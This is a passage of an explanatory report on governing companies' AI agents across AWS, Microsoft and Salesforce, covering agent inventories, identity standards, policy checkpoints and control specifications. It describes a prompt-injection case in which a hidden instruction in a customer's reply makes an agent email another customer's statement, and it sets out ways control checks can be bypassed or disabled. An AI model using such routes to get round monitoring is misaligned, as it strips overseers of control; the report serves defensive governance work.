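- its status, when and how the company last detected it, and the date of its next review

The purpose is the hardest field to fill in well. A guardian agent can check an email against a purpose such as "Sends reminders about premiums more than 30 days overdue, to the address on the policy", but "Supports the accounts team" rules out almost nothing.

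A company may have to enter much of this again for each platform. In spring 2026, Forrester found no sufficiently mature standard for a description that could move with an agent from the tool that built it to the systems that run and supervise it. Forrester expects companies to write the connections by hand until such a standard exists.

### Four places to look

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
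|---|---|---|
| Platform interfaces | Agents on platforms the company has connected, often with their owner, model and tools | Platforms and accounts nobody has connected; agents that run as ordinary code on a rented server |
| Scans of employees' machines | Recognised agents on computers the company manages, including ones their users never reported | Personal devices; new or disguised programs; agents in the cloud |
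| Network traffic | Programs that contact AI models or tools, even if no scan recognises them | Traffic between outside services that never crosses the company's network; agents whose traffic looks like ordinary web use |
| Identity logs | Agents that sign in with their own account, and the systems they use | Agents that use an employee's login or a shared account; systems with separate logins |

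Platform interfaces give the fullest records. Techzine's *MuleSoft Agent Fabric now detects agents wherever they are* describes scanners that Salesforce introduced in January 2026 for its own platform, Agentforce, and for those of AWS and Google. The scanners identify running agents within minutes and record their capabilities, models and, where available, data permissions. People still have to register custom-built agents by entering a web address, so any that nobody reports are left out, although Salesforce promised that there would be no visibility gaps.

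These connections need a lot of access. In June, Microsoft asked customers importing agents from AWS to supply a key that could run and delete agents as well as list them. The delete permission lets an administrator retire an AWS agent from Microsoft's console, but anyone who stole the key could delete agents too. In November, Microsoft introduced connections that don't store long-lived keys, for platforms that support them. This leaves less to steal but doesn't by itself limit what the connection can do.

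Scans of employees' machines find agents that no cloud platform would list, and they can also fill in several fields of the record. In May, Microsoft announced that Defender would show which device each local agent ran on, which MCP servers its user had set up for it, which identities it used, and which cloud resources those identities could reach. But such scans mostly look for known products, and even a long list of recognised agents won't include a script that an analyst wrote last week.

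Network traffic might reveal that script when it contacts a model. Microsoft's network controls cover agents on employees' devices and those built in Copilot Studio, and can help identify AI services the company hasn't approved. But unless the company decrypts the traffic, it may see only that a laptop contacted a model provider, which also happens when an employee uses a chatbot. Requests every ten seconds through the night would more strongly suggest an automated script.

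Identity logs have a similar problem, because ordinary software also signs in automatically, and there is much more of that software to sort through. ITPro cites a survey by the training organisation SANS, published in April 2026, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities, a category that includes much more than AI agents. Logan suggests another source, the logs that models generate, which show what an agent does, how often and at what cost. These logs reveal only agents whose model use the company can see, so this check would also miss agents run on an employee's private subscription.

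### Estimating what the search missed

Suppose the insurer finds 400 agents through platform interfaces and 300 through identity logs. After matching, 240 agents appear in both lists, so the insurer has found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different agents.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many exist. Of the 300 agents in the identity logs, the platform interfaces found 240, or 80%. If they found 80% of all agents, then the 400 they found are 80% of the total, and the total is 500:

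400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500

About 40 agents would be missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, returning it to the water, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is doubtful here. An agent that the IT department has approved probably runs on a connected platform and has its own account, so both methods find it. Both are likely to miss a script that runs on a personal laptop and uses its author's password. Suppose the insurer has 100 such scripts on top of the 500 agents. It still counts 400, 300 and 240, and the formula still gives 500, but the true total is 600, with 140 agents unseen instead of 40.

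The estimate also comes out too low when some agents are easy for both methods to find and others are hard, but not impossible, for both. The easy ones make up most of the overlap, so each method looks more thorough than it is.

Other mistakes raise the estimate. If the company fails to match 40 of the 240 shared agents because they appear under different names, the overlap falls to 200 and the estimate rises to 600. Agents that have shut down but remain in one of the lists have the same effect. An estimate of 500 could therefore be too high or too low, but an overestimate mostly means the company spends some time searching for agents that don't exist.

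A third search method that fails for different reasons, such as network monitoring, would help. The company could also test its searches by asking a few employees to set up 20 harmless agents of the kind most likely to be missed, without telling the searchers. If the searchers find five of the 20, they are catching roughly a quarter of such agents. If they also find ten real ones, there may be about 40 real ones in all. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, but it covers the agents the company knows least about.

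In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (June 2026), Montenegro argues against making complete coverage the goal. He borrows the idea of shrinkage from retail, where shops expect to lose some stock to theft and try to keep the loss tolerable. A company would likewise keep reducing the number of ungoverned agents and make someone responsible for those that remain. This is sensible, provided the company also considers what each agent can do, because one that can pay suppliers matters more than forty that summarise meeting notes.

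### The registries of Microsoft, AWS and Google

| | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the registry holds | Agents, with their owners, tools and risk; Entra holds their identities | Agents, tools, skills, MCP servers and custom resources | Agents, skills, MCP servers and other tools |
| Outside agents | Imports them from other platforms; accepts custom agents | Accepts manual entries, or reads details from an MCP or A2A address | Lets users add them directly |
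| Moving or sharing records | Connections copy other platforms' records in | AWS supplies tools for extracting records | Google plans links to other registries through an open specification |
| Status | On sale since May 2026; connections to other platforms still in preview in November | Generally available since August 2026 | In use; Google promised the links in June for "the coming months" |

Microsoft had two overlapping registries until the spring of 2026. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) announced that the registry pages in Entra would close on 1 May. According to Microsoft's guidance on the change, companies now use Agent 365 to find and manage agents and Entra to control their identities and access. The identity-security company Semperis says that the earlier preview also had "collections", which controlled which agents could discover one another, and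 that the current documentation focuses more on inventory, ownership, risk and lifecycle.

In April, Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release of its imports from other platforms for July, but in November it still described its platform connections as a preview.

The AWS registry began as a preview on 9 April, when AWS (2026) presented it mainly as a way for developers to find and reuse what colleagues had already built. Techzine's *AWS launches Agent Registry for managing AI agents* reports that each record shows who published an item, which protocols it uses and how to call it. An administrator can fill in a record by hand or give the registry an MCP or A2A address from which it retrieves the details. The second method does not depend on where an agent is hosted, so a record can describe an agent in another cloud, but someone has to know the address.

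AWS (2026) made the registry generally available on 31 August, although its migration guide had given the date as 6 August. The release gave the registry a new namespace, the technical label other software uses to find it, so customers had to move their existing records. AWS provided tools to extract the records, convert them to the new format and reload them. Customers can therefore get their data out, but AWS built the tools for moves within the same AWS account and region. Loading the records into Microsoft's or Google's registry would require a separate conversion.

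Google's registry is part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. According to Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, the registry gives each item a globally unique name and can restrict what agents send out. It can also pin tools and specifications to their approved versions, so that later changes don't go unnoticed. For the insurer, this would catch a changed tool, though not necessarily a new model.

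In April 2026, the start-up MolTrust wrote in *Registry Sprawl Is the New Agent Sprawl* that no protocol linked the three companies' registries. MolTrust sells portable agent identities for use alongside those registries, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. Google's proposal followed two months later and aims for federation, in which registries stay separate but can search one another's listings. Importing is simpler, but an imported copy can be wrong as soon as someone changes the original.

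Several vendors now want to hold the main registry of a company's agents. Microsoft calls Agent 365 the "single source of truth" for discovering and managing agents, and Techzine uses the same phrase to describe Salesforce's goal for its own product. In December AWS announced that its security service Continuum would be able to find agents in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, inside-it.ch reports. A company could end up with three master lists that disagree, and would then have to choose one and use the others as evidence to check it.

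### Proving identity across platforms

When invoice-bot-2 calls a program on Google's cloud, a registry entry on AWS doesn't help that program check whether the caller is genuine. Four existing technologies each solve part of this problem.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for identifying running programs. Invoice-bot-2 might have the identifier spiffe://insurer.example/invoice-bot-2 and a short-lived certificate or token proving that it may use that identifier. Two organisations can accept each other's identifiers once they have exchanged the public keys that verify them. AWS's new agent identities follow this standard. Montenegro notes that SPIFFE works with all the major clouds and that AgentCore accepts Microsoft's Entra for signing in. It is therefore becoming easier to prove a caller's identity across platforms.

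OAuth deals with permission. A server that the mail system trusts issues a token, which might let invoice-bot-2 send email from one mailbox for one hour. The token can also identify the user the agent is working for. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use one until it expires. They also tend to grant broad access, such as sending email, without specifying which emails.

Decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, let an agent prove that it controls a cryptographic key without relying on a cloud vendor's registry. Anyone can create one, so an identifier is only as informative as the statements trusted parties have signed about it. Forrester considers them the closest thing to a portable identity for agents, but says adoption is still early and mostly concerns dealings between organisations.

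The fourth technology is the Agent Card, a document in the A2A protocol that lists an agent's name, address and skills, and how callers should authenticate. Version 1.0 of A2A lets the publisher sign the card. Suppose the insurer wants to hand an overdue account to a debt-collection firm, whose agent's card lists arranging payment plans as a skill. The insurer's software obtains the firm's public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with the firm's private key signed the card, and nobody has altered it since.

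The insurer still doesn't know whether the agent is good at arranging payment plans. It also hasn't confirmed that the program answering at the listed address is the one on the card, which takes a separate check when the two connect. Most importantly, the signature doesn't show that the insurer has agreed to let this firm contact its customers, and the firm can't give itself that permission by signing its own card. Montenegro likewise describes signed cards as a mechanism for integrity, not authorisation.

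Websites face the same difficulty with Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development for checking which provider's agent is visiting. Biometric Update notes that the protocol verifies the provider but does not check whether the user authorised a particular action.

Combining the technologies helps, because a card can show the insurer's agent what to call, a SPIFFE identity can prove who is calling, and an OAuth token can show what the caller may do. But Montenegro thinks no identity system can close the gap that remains when people authorise a goal and the agent chooses the actions. If the accounts department told invoice-bot-2 to collect overdue premiums, nobody may have decided whether it could offer a 20% discount, in which case checking its credentials more carefully wouldn't show whether the discount was allowed.

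In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to them, Forrester reports.

### Shared directories

Google's proposal, Agentic Resource Discovery, is meant to make agents and tools searchable across organisations. A company publishes a catalogue file on its own web domain, and registries index it. An agent that finds a useful tool or another agent in a registry checks the accompanying proof of identity, then connects directly using that resource's own protocol. The specification has an open-source licence and builds on a data model from a working group at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Relying on web domains is practical because companies already own and protect theirs.

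Three earlier proposals, all from 2025, divide the work differently. The Agent Name Service is modeled on the system that turns web addresses into server locations. Each name includes the agent's provider, capability and version, which a caller can check using certificates. The specification is fairly concrete about naming, but somebody has to run the registration authority and settle disputes over names. The domain registrar GoDaddy has adopted the idea, so it has an experienced operator, though one with a commercial interest.

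AGNTCY began at the networking company Cisco, which transferred it to the Linux Foundation in July 2025. It includes a common format for describing agents and a directory spread across many servers. The directory derives each record's identifier from its contents, so an altered record no longer matches its identifier. AGNTCY has the clearest governance of the three because a foundation with several corporate members oversees it. It has also published working code.

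NANDA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps a small central index that points to longer, signed descriptions stored elsewhere. An agent's owner can update the description without changing the index, which would suit agents that change often. NANDA is more of a research programme than a settled standard, and it is unclear who would run the index if companies came to depend on it.

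None of these proposals appears to be nearly as widely adopted as MCP. Lists of sponsors and published code show interest, but the insurer would want to know how many of the firms it deals with have listed their agents, and whether they keep the listings up to date.

Even a popular directory would contain only agents whose owners want them found. It could help the insurer choose a debt-collection agent, but it would not have helped the insurer find invoice-bot-2, whose author didn't tell her own IT department about it. The insurer also has good reason to keep most of its internal agents out of a public directory, since a list of their addresses and skills would be useful to an attacker.

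## How could agents' actions be routed through a neutral checkpoint?

The insurer needs a checkpoint between invoice-bot-2 and the mail system to stop the agent's emails, because a registry entry can't block them. Computer security has had a strict definition of such a checkpoint since 1972, when James P. Anderson described a "reference monitor" in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment. It must always be invoked, so that no program can bypass it, and it must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

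An organisation that owns the whole computer can build such a monitor into the operating system. The insurer cannot, because its agent runs on AWS's servers and sends email through Microsoft's.

To be always invoked, the checkpoint has to lie on every route from the agent to the mail system. The insurer could close the other routes by limiting which addresses its AWS account may contact. Or it could give the mail credentials only to the checkpoint, so that direct calls fail wherever they come from. The second method is more dependable, but it works only with tools that can restrict access this way, and Microsoft decides what its mail system can restrict.

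The checkpoint has to be protected against tampering by the companies that operate its machines, as well as by the agent. If it runs on AWS, AWS's engineers could in principle alter it. If the insurer ran it on its own machines instead, AWS would have no access to the checkpoint but would still control the network that carries the agent's calls there.

The size condition is hard to meet for much of what a guardian agent is supposed to do. An engineer could thoroughly test a few pages of code that enforce one rule, such as sending reminders only to the address on the policy, but nobody can test a language model that thoroughly. A supplier that updates its hosted checkpoint every week also gives customers little time to test each version. A company can keep the critical part small by treating a model's output as advice and letting only simple code block actions.

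### Where the checkpoint could sit

Suppose a customer's reply to a reminder contains a hidden instruction to send another customer's account statement to a new address. Invoice-bot-2 reads the reply and prepares the email. The insurer could put an enforcement point, which allows, changes or blocks an action, in at least six locations.

| Location | What it can observe | What it can stop | Whose cooperation it needs |
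|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The calls and messages that pass through it, with their contents | A call, before it reaches the tool | Whoever configures the agent; ideally also the tool's owner, who can refuse calls that avoid the gateway |
| Hooks in the agent's runtime | Potentially the agent's inputs, model calls, tool calls and memory | Any step that has a hook | The maker of the agent framework or platform |
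| Employee's machine | Programs, files and connections on that machine | A program, or its access to a file or address | The device's owner and the maker of its operating system |
| Network | Where traffic comes from and goes to; its contents only after decryption | A connection | Whoever runs the network, which for a cloud agent includes the cloud provider |
| Identity system | Requests for credentials, but little of what the agent does with them | Further access, though existing credentials may work until they expire | Every tool that has to accept the credentials |
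| Hardware | Which software is running and, in some designs, the model's output | The agent's whole environment, or an action the model is about to write | The machine's owner, the chip maker and sometimes the company that hosts the model |

A gateway works well for this email because it receives the address and text before Microsoft does. The gateway may not have the customer's reply that prompted the email, since the agent could have read that reply by another route. Hooks inside the runtime, the software that runs the agent step by step, can supply that history. At each hook, the runtime pauses and calls the company's policy software. Controls on employees' machines don't help here because invoice-bot-2 runs in the cloud.

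Aviatrix, a cloud-security company that sells a firewall, calls the network "the one layer the agent doesn't control" in a comment on Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*. A firewall keeps working when the agent's own software is compromised. But the misdirected statement travels over an encrypted connection to the same Microsoft server as every proper reminder, so the firewall would have little basis for blocking it.

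An identity system can act earlier by limiting what the agent may attempt. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that it issue short-lived credentials whose permissions can be narrowed but not expanded as one agent passes work to another. If an accounts clerk lets invoice-bot-2 read accounts and send email but not edit policies, no helper that the agent starts can edit policies either. In Tallam's test of 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, the software calculated the remaining permissions correctly every time and rejected every attempt to pass on more. The misdirected email would still go out, because the agent needs permission to send email.

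Tallam also describes controls that limit which data an agent can retrieve. If the customer database released only the record of the person invoice-bot-2 was writing to, the agent would have no one else's statement to leak. An insurer that runs its own database can add this control without asking AWS or Microsoft, and may get more protection from it than from a checkpoint on someone else's cloud.

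Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes using hardware to enforce policy while the model is writing its output. A model chooses each piece of text from a list of scored candidates. Software in a sealed area of the processor removes every candidate that the policy forbids at that point, so the model can't complete a forbidden action. Sharma concedes that this checks the form of an action rather than its purpose, so a well-formed email with the wrong statement attached could still pass. The method also needs access to the candidates' scores, which a company renting a model over the internet usually can't control at this level of detail, so the company that hosts the model would have to run the check.

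Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, the hardware-backed system that Microsoft has joined, could serve as a last resort against an agent whose software is fully compromised. But for invoice-bot-2, AWS would have to run the equipment and let the insurer decide when to use it.

### Seven points in an agent's work

Tallam divides an agent's work into seven mediation points, where outside software could inspect the work and intervene. For invoice-bot-2 they would be:

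1. **Plan formation.** The agent decides to read the overdue accounts and write to each customer.
2. **Context retrieval.** It fetches the accounts and any replies.
3. **Tool selection.** It picks the email tool.
4. **Argument generation.** It fills in the address and the text.
5. **Action commit.** The call leaves for the mail system.
6. **Output return.** The mail system's response comes back to the agent.
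7. **Audit emission.** The supervising software seals a record of what happened.

The wrong address appears when the agent fills in the email, so a checkpoint at that point could replace it with the address on the policy. Once the call has gone out, the only remedy is to undo the action, which is impossible for a sent email. Tallam therefore wants companies to authorise irreversible actions explicitly. The design offers six ways to intervene: pausing, referring the decision to a higher authority, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the action, waiting for a condition, and rolling back.

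Inspection at several points can also catch harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email a debt-collection firm, but doing both in one session could leak the file. A checkpoint that judges each tool call on its own would allow both.

All this depends on what the makers of runtimes expose, as Tallam admits. Every runtime exposes the point where a tool call leaves. Few expose the plan, which Tallam considers the most valuable point to check, and runtimes vary in how much they expose of the steps between the plan and the call. If the design can check only the outgoing call, it achieves a fraction of its defensive value. Tallam also leaves open how to keep one tamper-evident record of a task that crosses several clouds. The insurer would want such a record after a leak that began on AWS and left through Microsoft.

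### The Agent Control Standard and the Agent Control Specification

In 2026, two projects with the same acronym, ACS, set out to give policy software a common way to attach to agents. The security start-up Zenity began one of them, the Agent Control Standard, which launched in San Francisco on 27 May. Montenegro says a hook should trigger when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or calls another agent. Policy software then returns a verdict of allow, deny or modify. According to CIO Influence, this happens inline, before the action reaches a production system.

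*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) gives a longer list of verdicts: permit, deny, modify, ask and defer. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the Agent Control Standard. Asking is useful when invoice-bot-2 proposes an unusual payment plan, which the accounts department may want to consider before anyone permits or denies it.

The Agent Control Standard plans to extend MCP and A2A in a later version so that they support deny and modify, according to an undated roadmap in a copy of its repository. Until then, a company can block a call made over either protocol only in the agent's platform or at a gateway. By September 2026 the standard had joined the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a software security non-profit, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*.

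Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification on 2 June, six days after the Zenity launch. In a post that day, *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), Microsoft complained that controls are scattered across prompts, code, gateways and frameworks. The specification defines eight points for checks: when the agent starts and shuts down, on its input and final output, and before and after each call to a model or tool.

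A portable file lists which rules apply at which points in an agent's operation. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders, so the file attaches a rule to the point before a tool call. Two programs written in different languages can load the same file and reach the same verdict on the same email. The four verdicts in the launch text are allow, warn, deny and escalate. Microsoft's later documentation adds transform, which returns an altered version, such as a message with sensitive details removed.

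Microsoft's policy software decides whether to allow an agent's action, but relies on a host program to enforce the decision. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, the reader builds a host program around an email tool. The host describes the proposed call to the policy software, receives a verdict and enforces it. A host that ignored a denial could still send the email.

The policy software also keeps no memory between calls, which makes its decisions easy to reproduce but means the host has to supply everything relevant, including any confidential file the agent read earlier. Tallam objects that feeding a session's history into such a system causes errors and slows it down. Relying on the host also makes the check less independent, because the host may belong to the platform vendor, and a verdict can be wrong if the host leaves something out.

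Only the Agent Control Standard has a hook for the move from planning to execution, which is close to the point Tallam values most. The eight points in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification don't include the plan, but the specification does check the model's response, which may include part of the plan.

### Which frameworks support them

Support for both comes largely through adapters, pieces of code that connect a framework's existing hooks to the policy software. In June, the contributor bar-capsule (2026) submitted three for the Agent Control Standard in *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*. Claude Code and Cursor are coding tools, and NAT is probably Nvidia's NeMo Agent Toolkit. According to the submission, the adapters work, pass their tests, and need no changes to the agent's code. The submission was still an open proposal at that stage, and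 the standard was only at version 0.1.0.

The Agent Control Specification appears to cover more frameworks. Microsoft says its adapters can guard agents built with the Microsoft Agent Framework. Kai's personal website, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, also lists LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI, Semantic Kernel, the development kits of OpenAI and Anthropic, and MCP tools. CrewAI's open-source lead, IBM and KPMG have endorsed the project, but this doesn't show that the companies' products enforce the verdicts. In June, Microsoft still called the project a public preview and warned that details could change.

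A third project has a similar name. Strands Agents' *Agent Control* describes hooks that apply centrally managed rules to agents built with Strands, an open-source framework from AWS. The rules can block an action or prompt the agent to rewrite its output.

Most of these are frameworks or tools that a company runs for itself. If the insurer had built invoice-bot-2 with LangChain on a rented AWS server, its engineers could add an adapter. If it had built the agent in Salesforce, it would depend on Salesforce to offer suitable hooks and obey the verdicts. A common specification would make that easier for Salesforce but wouldn't require it.

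### Inside the agent's process or outside it

The Agent Control Specification is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which combines policy enforcement, identity, sandboxing and audit. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that the toolkit's policy engine shares a process with the agents it controls. They quote the toolkit's description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Other code in that process could in principle bypass the checks, as with any embedded guardian.

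The reliability of a check that runs in the same process as the agent depends on the attack. If a hidden instruction misleads the model, the model can still only request a tool call, which the check can refuse. The check is much less reliable if the attacker has supplied a malicious add-on that runs as code in the same process.

AgentKernel puts a separate security kernel around the agent. The agent reaches models, tools and stored data only through three adapters that the kernel controls, and the kernel holds the agent's private key. Before a tool runs, the kernel determines which files and network addresses it may use. On Linux, the kernel enforces those limits with eBPF, which runs checks inside the operating system. The limits also apply to any program the tool starts. A malicious email tool could therefore contact the mail server but not an attacker's website.

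These limits wouldn't catch the misdirected statement, because it goes through the permitted mail server. To catch it, AgentKernel uses a layer of rules and, where necessary, a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's goal.

Zou and colleagues say that AgentKernel can run as a gateway, a separate companion process or a library embedded in the agent's application. An embedded library would share the agent's process, which is what they criticize about Microsoft's toolkit. They respond that the agent would still have no credentials or direct connections to bypass the kernel. If so, withholding credentials matters at least as much as where the checkpoint runs, and a company using Microsoft's toolkit could withhold them too. Zou and colleagues accept that their security argument fails if the agent has any other route to its tools, and they leave closing those routes to whoever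 deploys the system.

AgentKernel would also be difficult to use on infrastructure that others own. The insurer could install the Linux checks on a server it rents and administers, but not on Salesforce's servers. Zou and colleagues note that eBPF has limited availability on Windows and macOS, so employees' laptops would need something else. They also don't claim to meet Anderson's requirement that the trusted part of the system be small. That part includes the kernel, the adapters, part of the operating system and a central registry. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge any agent's identity.

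The case for AgentKernel over the toolkit is based on design rather than a head-to-head test. Zou and colleagues derive AgentKernel's guarantees from its architecture and leave formal proofs to other papers. They rated the toolkit from its public documentation and code as of May 2026, and describe the ratings as their own unaudited judgements.

### How many actions a checkpoint would cover

Suppose the insurer's agents take 1,000 actions in an hour. Registered agents take 90% of them, 80% of those pass through a checkpoint, and the checkpoint can block 90% of what it receives:

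1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 648

More than a third of the actions escape control, even though each percentage seems respectable on its own. Unregistered agents take 100 of these actions. Another 180 come from registered agents but never reach a checkpoint, perhaps because they pass directly between two outside services. The remaining 72 reach a checkpoint that can record but not stop them.

Raising the share of actions that pass through a checkpoint from 80% to 90% would cover 81 more actions. Raising either registration or blocking by ten percentage points would add 72. If the costs are similar, the insurer should start with routing, which is the weakest of the three.

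Like a plain count of agents, this calculation doesn't account for how much harm each action could do. If the hour includes 20 payments and all of them are among the 352 uncovered actions, the insurer could block none of them, even with 65% coverage overall. Separate figures for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would be more useful. Even those would only measure how many actions the insurer could block, and the insurer would still have to recognise the harmful ones.

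### How much time the checks would take

Fifty checks of 100 milliseconds each, one after another, add five seconds to a task:

50 × 100 milliseconds = 5,000 milliseconds = 5 seconds

A fairly short task could need that many checks. With all eight of Microsoft's points switched on, a task with twelve model calls and twelve tool calls would trigger 52: one each at start-up, input, output and shutdown, plus one before and one after each of the 24 calls. A five-second delay wouldn't matter for reminders that go out overnight, but a customer waiting for an answer would notice it.

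Applying fixed rules takes up very little of this time. In a test with 32 rules, Tallam's software averaged 5 to 15 millionths of a second per decision, so 50 decisions would take less than a millisecond. But Tallam simulated the agent and the systems that carry out the decisions. In practice, most of the delay would come from those systems and from anything the checkpoint has to consult. Tallam estimates that network controls act in under a millisecond and identity systems in tens of milliseconds, while a detailed check on data could take seconds.

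Consulting a language model could take even longer. If 45 of the 50 checks take 10 milliseconds each and the other five need a model for two seconds each, the total is about 10.5 seconds, almost all of it from the five model checks.

Hardware checks have a similar problem. According to Sharma, a processor takes 200 milliseconds or more to prove remotely what it is running, so 50 proofs would take at least 10 seconds. In the healthcare example, the system therefore asks for proof only once every 60 seconds and relies on the result in between. Sharma aims for each check during that minute to take less than a millisecond, but nobody has yet confirmed that speed on production hardware.

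Independence from the platform vendors can also add delay. A call between two services on AWS might have to leave AWS, reach the insurer's checkpoint and come back. The insurer could avoid this detour by running a copy of the checkpoint inside each cloud and managing the copies centrally. But it would then have to trust AWS not to interfere with the copy on AWS's machines, which would weaken the protection against tampering that Anderson's condition requires.

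### What happens when the checkpoint fails

If the checkpoint stops responding, a company can let its agents continue unchecked (failing open) or make them stop (failing closed). Microsoft's Agent Control Specification fails closed. An error in the policy software produces a denial, and the host must block an action that needs approval if there is no way to obtain it. This again relies on the host, which must not treat a missing response as permission. In Tallam's design, an action that needs a control's confirmation doesn't proceed if that control reports a failure. Sharma's system halts an agent that has been out of contact for longer than permitted, on the ground that in safety-critical work halting is better than acting on an outdated policy.

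For invoice-bot-2, stopping is the sensible default when the checkpoint fails, since a late reminder does little harm and a leaked statement could do a lot. For an agent that sends help to customers whose cars have broken down, stopping might do more harm than an hour without supervision. A neutral checkpoint makes a failure more serious, because one fault could stop the company's agents on AWS, Microsoft and Salesforce at once. But if the checkpoint fails open, letting actions through unchecked, anyone able to overload it could switch off supervision on all three.

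The insurer can use different rules for different actions. For low-stakes work, Tallam would let some controls finish after the action and try to reverse the action if a control fails. During an outage, the insurer might let its agents keep reading accounts, hold their emails in a queue and refuse any change to bank details.

It could also keep a copy of the latest policy close to each agent and rely on that copy for a limited time. The number of actions taken under an old policy is the rate of work multiplied by the delay, so an agent that sends 200 emails an hour would send 600 during a three-hour outage. Sharma applies this calculation to a hypothetical healthcare system with 5,000 agents, each making 100 recommendations an hour. If a new policy took 14 days to reach them, they would make 168 million recommendations under the old one. Only the recommendations that the new policy would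 have changed are a problem, and there might be very few.

The time limit should therefore depend on what the agent does and how often its policy changes. The insurer should also switch off the checkpoint on a quiet day to see whether the emails stop.

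## Can one policy be enforced on different platforms?

A checkpoint in front of the mail system needs a rule to apply. Suppose the insurer's rule is "customer data may not leave the European Union". The insurer has agents on AWS, Microsoft and Salesforce, and it needs the rule to produce the same decision on all three.

### From proposed action to verdict

Invoice-bot-2 tries to email a customer's payment history to a debt-collection firm. The gateway, acting as the enforcement point, holds the email and sends a request to the decision point, the component that applies policy. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei that reduces each request to who is acting (here, invoice-bot-2), what the action is (sending), and what it acts on (a payment history).

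The decision point then gathers facts that the email doesn't contain. It looks up the agent's record in the registry, checks whether a payment history counts as customer data, and finds out where the firm's mail server is. It also checks any credentials that came with the request, such as a signed approval from the compliance department. If the server is in Zurich, the email would leave the EU, so the decision point returns "deny" and the gateway discards the email. In AgenticRei, an error, a timeout or a missing rule also results in a denial.

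Policy software can give a more detailed answer than yes or no. In Tallam's example, an agent fetches a quarterly report to summarise it. The software lets the agent read the report but replaces some personal details with stand-in codes. It also stops the agent from writing to outside destinations for the rest of the session. The insurer could similarly send the firm a case number instead of a name, although its lawyers might still count the result as customer data.

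### One rule, three vocabularies

Each platform would describe the same situation differently. The invented entries below show the kind of mismatch the insurer would have to resolve.

| What the rule depends on | AWS | Microsoft | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether this is customer data | A storage folder tagged "personal" | A document labelled "Confidential" | A field in a contact record, with no label |
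| Whether it is leaving the EU | "Call tool: send_message" | "Send mail" | "Share record" |
| Who is acting | A role that several agents may use | The agent's own identity | The employee the agent works for |

The tag "personal" might also cover the insurer's own staff, and "Confidential" might cover board papers. If the insurer translates both as "customer data", it will block some harmless messages, but if it translates neither, it will miss leaks. The labels don't record which data is about customers, so someone has to label the data again; a better translation program wouldn't help. Also, when an agent reads a labelled document and writes two sentences about it in an email, the email may not carry the label.

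The action names give little information about where data goes. "Share record" may not move any data, but it can let someone in New York open a record stored in Frankfurt. If an agent uses an AI model that runs outside the EU, customer data can leave the EU as soon as the agent includes it in a request to the model. A platform might log that request as "generate text".

Differences in identity matter most when a rule has exceptions. For example, a rule might make an exception for claims handlers who send a file to a hospital abroad. Salesforce's entry names the employee, so the decision point can check whether she is a claims handler. AWS's entry gives only a role, so the decision point has to find the employee's name elsewhere, refuse a legitimate request, or trust what the agent says about her.

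Joshi and colleagues offer partial remedies for the problems with labels and identities. Their policy language can use a hierarchy of data types, in which a children's cancer record is a kind of health record, and a health record is a kind of protected information. A rule about protected information then covers all of them. The insurer could place each platform's labels under "customer data" and write the EU rule once. Someone would still have to place every new label correctly. AgenticRei denies anything that no rule permits, but a broad permission to send email could let through data whose label was misplaced.

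The policy specifies which authority must sign identity credentials. An agent can't obtain an exception with a credential that describes its user as a compliance officer unless that authority signed it.

The verdict needs translating too. Montenegro calls the Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification incompatible in their details. For example, the Agent Control Standard's longer list of verdicts includes "defer", which Microsoft's list lacks. The insurer could translate it as "escalate", which would interrupt a person unnecessarily, or as "deny", which might end the task.

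Rule changes have the same problem. Forrester found no standard message that a central system could send to every platform to withdraw an agent's access to a tool, lower its spending limit or start requiring approval. In a February 2026 poll of 47 technology vendors, it found that 92% had assigned a product manager or team to governing agents. But it described integration between the standards as "nobody's job yet".

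### When two permitted actions break a rule

Even a perfect translation of each action doesn't catch harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing a debt-collection firm. For example, invoice-bot-2 might be allowed to read payment histories and to use a translation service in the United States for its standard letters. If it reads a payment history and then uses the translation service, customer data may have left the EU.

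Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore make the agent's history part of every decision. They define a policy as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- π_j is one policy, number j in the organisation's set.
- A is the agent, with its registered details.
- P_i is its path so far: the i steps it has completed, each with a type, an input and an output.
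- s* is the action it proposes next, which has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ is the shared state, meaning relevant facts about what all the organisation's agents have done.

The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate policy j. It must return the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

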